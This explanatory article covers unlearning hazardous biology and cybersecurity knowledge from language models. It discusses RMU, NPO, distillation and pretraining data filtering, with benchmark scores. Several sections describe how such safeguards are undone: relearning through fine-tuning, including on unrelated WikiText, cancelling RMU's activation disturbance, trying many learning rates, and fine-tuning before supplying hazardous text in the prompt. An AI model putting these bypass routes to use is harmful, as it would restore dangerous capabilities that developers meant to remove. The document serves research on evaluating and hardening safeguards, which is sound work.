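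Li and colleagues checked the public questions against 122 sensitive biology questions that they had dropped and kept private. Both before and after unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may answer factual questions correctly but be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

A model can score above the 25 percent baseline without knowing any biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, so they discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. This left 868 questions.

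### Flooding one layer with noise

RMU trains the model on a forget set and a retain set. For biology, the forget set consists of the research papers behind the questions, and for cybersecurity it consists of passages from GitHub. It doesn't include the test questions. The retain set is WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Training minimises

L = mean over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · mean over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

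h(t) is the list of activations at one chosen layer for token t, and h₀(t) is the corresponding list in the original model, whose weights stay frozen. The vector u is a random direction of length 1, drawn once and then kept fixed. The constant c sets how large the activations on forget tokens should become, and α sets how much the retain set counts. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared differences.

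In an invented example with two activations, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A forget token with activations (1, 2) contributes 25 + 36 = 61 to the loss. If training moves its activations to (5, 7), it contributes only 2. If the same training shifts one activation of a retain token by 0.1, and α is 1,200, that shift adds 1,200 × 0.1² = 12 to the loss. The model therefore learns to change its activations on forget text while hardly changing them on retain text.

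Later layers process the oversized activations poorly, and the model's answers on the subject degrade badly. An earlier version of the method steered activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice. Li and colleagues then found that the method worked because of the size of the activations, and that a random direction was just as effective.

RMU changes the weights of only the chosen layer and the two before it. In Zephyr-7B the chosen layer is the seventh, so all later layers keep their original weights and any knowledge those weights encode.

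### Gradient ascent and its missing floor

Gradient ascent, the reverse training that works poorly on the Harry Potter books, acts on the model's answers instead of its activations. It minimises

L_GA = mean of log p(y|x)

over the forget set, where p(y|x) is the probability of the text y that the model should unlearn, given the prompt x. This loss has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of an answer from 50 to 5 percent reduces the loss by 2.3, and cutting it from 5 to 0.5 percent reduces it by another 2.3. Training therefore keeps pushing on the weights long after the answer has become unlikely, which helps explain the damage to other abilities. Ren and colleagues add that results depend heavily on the exact training settings.

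Gradient difference, a common remedy, adds ordinary training on a retain set. Another, negative preference optimization (NPO), replaces the loss with one that levels off:

L_NPO = (2/β) · mean of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for the same text, and β controls how quickly the loss flattens. With β at 1, the first tenfold cut in probability reduces the loss by 1.20 and the next by only 0.17. RMU also has an end point, because its forget loss is zero when the activations equal c·u.

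Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and its variants as methods intended to remove knowledge, and RMU as one intended to suppress it. In later tests, both kinds of method suppressed knowledge more than they removed it.

### Scores before and after RMU

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models and measured general knowledge with MMLU.

| Model | Biology (WMDP) | Cybersecurity (WMDP) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
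|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three earlier unlearning methods did far worse than RMU on Zephyr-7B. Biology accuracy remained between 43.8 and 59.5 percent, and general-knowledge accuracy still fell by 6.9 to 17.4 percentage points.

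RMU lowered the MMLU average only slightly, but accuracy fell more in subjects close to the hazardous knowledge. RMU halved Zephyr-7B's accuracy on ordinary virology and cut its accuracy on computer security from 65 to 45 percent. Yi-34B's accuracy on computer security fell even more, from 84 to 46 percent. Accuracy on college biology fell much less.

The damage is partly due to using WikiText as the retain set, because it contains little that would help the method separate hazardous virology from textbook virology. The researchers had collected retain sets of general biology and computing, but RMU worked better with WikiText because the model relearned some of the unwanted material from text close to the forget set. They didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage.

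### Signs that the knowledge was still there

The first tests of RMU were encouraging. Linear probes trained to extract the right answers from the unlearned model's activations did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a prompt that would make Yi-34B answer a dangerous question succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. This search used only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, but it suggests that RMU could add some protection on a hosted service, where users can't access the weights.

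When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based, and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP score recovered. They concluded that RMU does not protect open-weight models and limited their claims to hosted models, whose provider can apply unlearning just before deployment.

A recovered score doesn't by itself prove that the knowledge had stayed in the weights, because the extra training might have taught it afresh. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) therefore gives the original model the same extra training and compares the two on test questions kept out of it:

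recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

If the original model reached 64 percent and the unlearned one 60 percent, the recovery rate would be 94 percent. A model that could only guess would have a rate of 39 percent, so the baseline is 39 percent rather than zero. In the experiments, after both RMU and gradient difference, retraining brought accuracy close to its original level on facts the models had learned in their original training. Most of the information had evidently stayed in the weights.

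The unlearning may have been too weak because the methods also had to protect the model's other abilities, so the researchers tested stronger versions. Retraining could still recover the forgotten answers, even when the unlearning had badly damaged the rest of the model.

*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, examined an unlearned model's activations instead of retraining it. Cancelling the disturbance that RMU causes in the activations mostly restored coherent answers on hazardous topics and recovered much, but not all, of the knowledge. RMU thus seems to have a shallow effect, which is this disturbance, and a deeper one that remains after the disturbance is cancelled.

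This may also explain why the linear probes failed. If the junk stops later layers from retrieving a fact, the fact never appears in the activations for a probe to read, even though those layers' weights still encode it.

### Relearning from unrelated text

Training on harmless, unrelated text gives clearer evidence of suppression. An encyclopaedia article about a football club contains no virology, so if a model gets better at virology after training on many such articles, the knowledge must already have been in its weights.

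O'Brien and colleagues ran this test on circuit breaking, a method related to RMU. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations on harmful text point at right angles to their original direction, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. Fine-tuning the model on WikiText quickly undid the protection.

The experiment controlled for the possibility that WikiText itself contained useful biology. Other models, whose original training data had never included the hazardous material, did not improve after the same fine-tuning, so the text supplied no relevant knowledge. Fine-tuning on it apparently disturbed the shallow change that had been hiding the knowledge. Customers could do the same by accident when they adapt a model to their own documents.

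Rounding could in principle have a similar effect. People often store weights with fewer digits so that a model fits on a smaller computer. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.4 and erases the change. Some methods alter the weights as little as possible to protect the model's other abilities, and these would be the most vulnerable.

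### Attempts to harden unlearning in 2026

Some newer methods score better than RMU before anyone tampers with the model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower accuracy than RMU in biology and cybersecurity, and slightly higher scores on general knowledge, on both Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B.

However, a lower score is weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* describes a method that cut Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity accuracy from 43.1 to 26.5 percent while lowering its general knowledge score by less than one point. That accuracy is at least as low as RMU's result, and the method doesn't change any of the model's weights.

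Resistance to further training is a harder standard to meet. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) took models that had gone through several well-known unlearning methods and retrained them on biology text that did not include the test questions. None of the methods prevented relearning once the researchers had tried enough learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. A defence that works only at some learning rates offers little protection, because an attacker can try others.

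*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that relearning can take very little data. After NPO, Zephyr-7B answered 26 percent of the biology questions correctly. Three passes through a small relearning set raised this to 51 percent, and in a test with 60 examples it reached 63 percent, roughly the model's score before any unlearning. When the researchers combined NPO with their own method, which prepares the model to resist relearning, 60 examples raised accuracy only to 36 percent. This is a large improvement, but an attacker would probably use more than 60 examples.

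*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also made RMU more resistant to relearning, by adding a component that acts on less prominent patterns in the activations. Sharpness-aware training, an earlier proposal meant to make the model's behaviour less sensitive to small changes in its weights, gave only small and inconsistent benefits in the same experiments.

### Copying the outputs into a fresh model

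If the old weights are the problem, a developer can replace them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first experimented on two small models of 100 million weights each. They trained one on English and Korean, and the other, the "oracle", only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

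Then they trained both on Korean for up to 500 steps. The bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. The unlearning had been nearly perfect by the usual comparison with a retrained model, yet the weights still encoded a great deal of Korean.

A third model, started from random weights and trained to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Training one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher, is known as distillation. It transfers what the teacher's outputs reveal, but mostly doesn't transfer knowledge encoded only in its weights.

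Developers normally have no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They tried RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model towards uniform guesses on the forget set. In each case the fresh copy resisted relearning better than the unlearned model, and sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when unlearning had damaged the teacher's other skills. This happened in a test where models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division, and RMU left the teacher with only 62 percent accuracy on the skills it was supposed to keep.

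Training a fresh model is expensive. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. Each damaged weight is

w_damaged = (1 − m) · w + m · b · N

where w is the weight after unlearning, N is random noise, b scales the noise and m sets how much of the old weight to discard. With m at 0.6, b at 0.1 and N at 0.5, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.35. A higher m destroys more of the hidden knowledge but makes the repair longer.

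In the small-scale tests, UNDO at its strongest setting matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

The results on WMDP were less impressive. UNDO made Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion weights, more resistant to relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but its general knowledge score fell by 4.88 percent on average. Some rival methods achieved a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used text equal to only 0.015 percent of the model's original training data. Unlearning beforehand would add little cost for a company that already distils its large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

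### Leaving the material out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues tested the more thorough alternative of never training on the material. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and others on filtered versions.

The filter starts with a list of technical terms that a language model extracted from the biology forget set. More than 90 percent of documents contain too few of these terms to cause concern and go straight into the training data. The stricter version of the filter discards all the others, which make up 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training phase. In the final phase, the milder version adds a classifier that checks the flagged documents and keeps the harmless ones, so it discards about 5 percent instead of 9. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

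The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On hazardous biology, they scored near chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the other options. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, circuit breaking suppressed the answers slightly better than filtering did, at least before any tampering with the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning throughout, outperforming the safeguards added after training by more than a factor of ten. The table compares this with the other results.

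| Safeguard | Further training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NPO on Zephyr-7B | 60 examples | Accuracy back to 63% |
| NPO with added resistance, on Zephyr-7B | 60 examples | Accuracy limited to 36% |
| Unlearning followed by distillation, on small models | 500 steps | In some cases, almost as resistant as a model trained on filtered data |
| Data filtering, 6.9 billion weights | 10,000 steps | Still resistant |

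The rows come from different models and tests, so they show orders of magnitude at best. Even the longest attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and a determined group could continue longer or collect better data. The unfiltered model was also weak by current standards, with about 50 percent accuracy on the biology questions. A stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn.

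Data filtering has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, no leading developer had explained precisely what it removed or how it measured success.

Teaching the models false information instead of withholding the truth brought no convincing benefit. The team mixed papers rewritten to include deliberate errors into the training data, expecting this to make the models harder to retrain. Fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology taught the models to spot plausible answers.

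### Dangerous text in the prompt

A model that was never trained on a dangerous paper can still use information from one if it is included in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary with each question. Connecting such a model to a search engine could therefore supply much of what the filter left out, although a person who can find the right paper may not need the model's help to use it.

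Circuit breaking partly closes this gap. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking mostly failed to answer, even when the prompt contained the solution. But none of the combinations withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

A model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage for a hosted service. A provider could train its model without the hazardous papers and keep them in a separate database that only vetted researchers can access. It would then rely less on a classifier, like the one on Claude Fable 5, to infer the purpose of each biology question.
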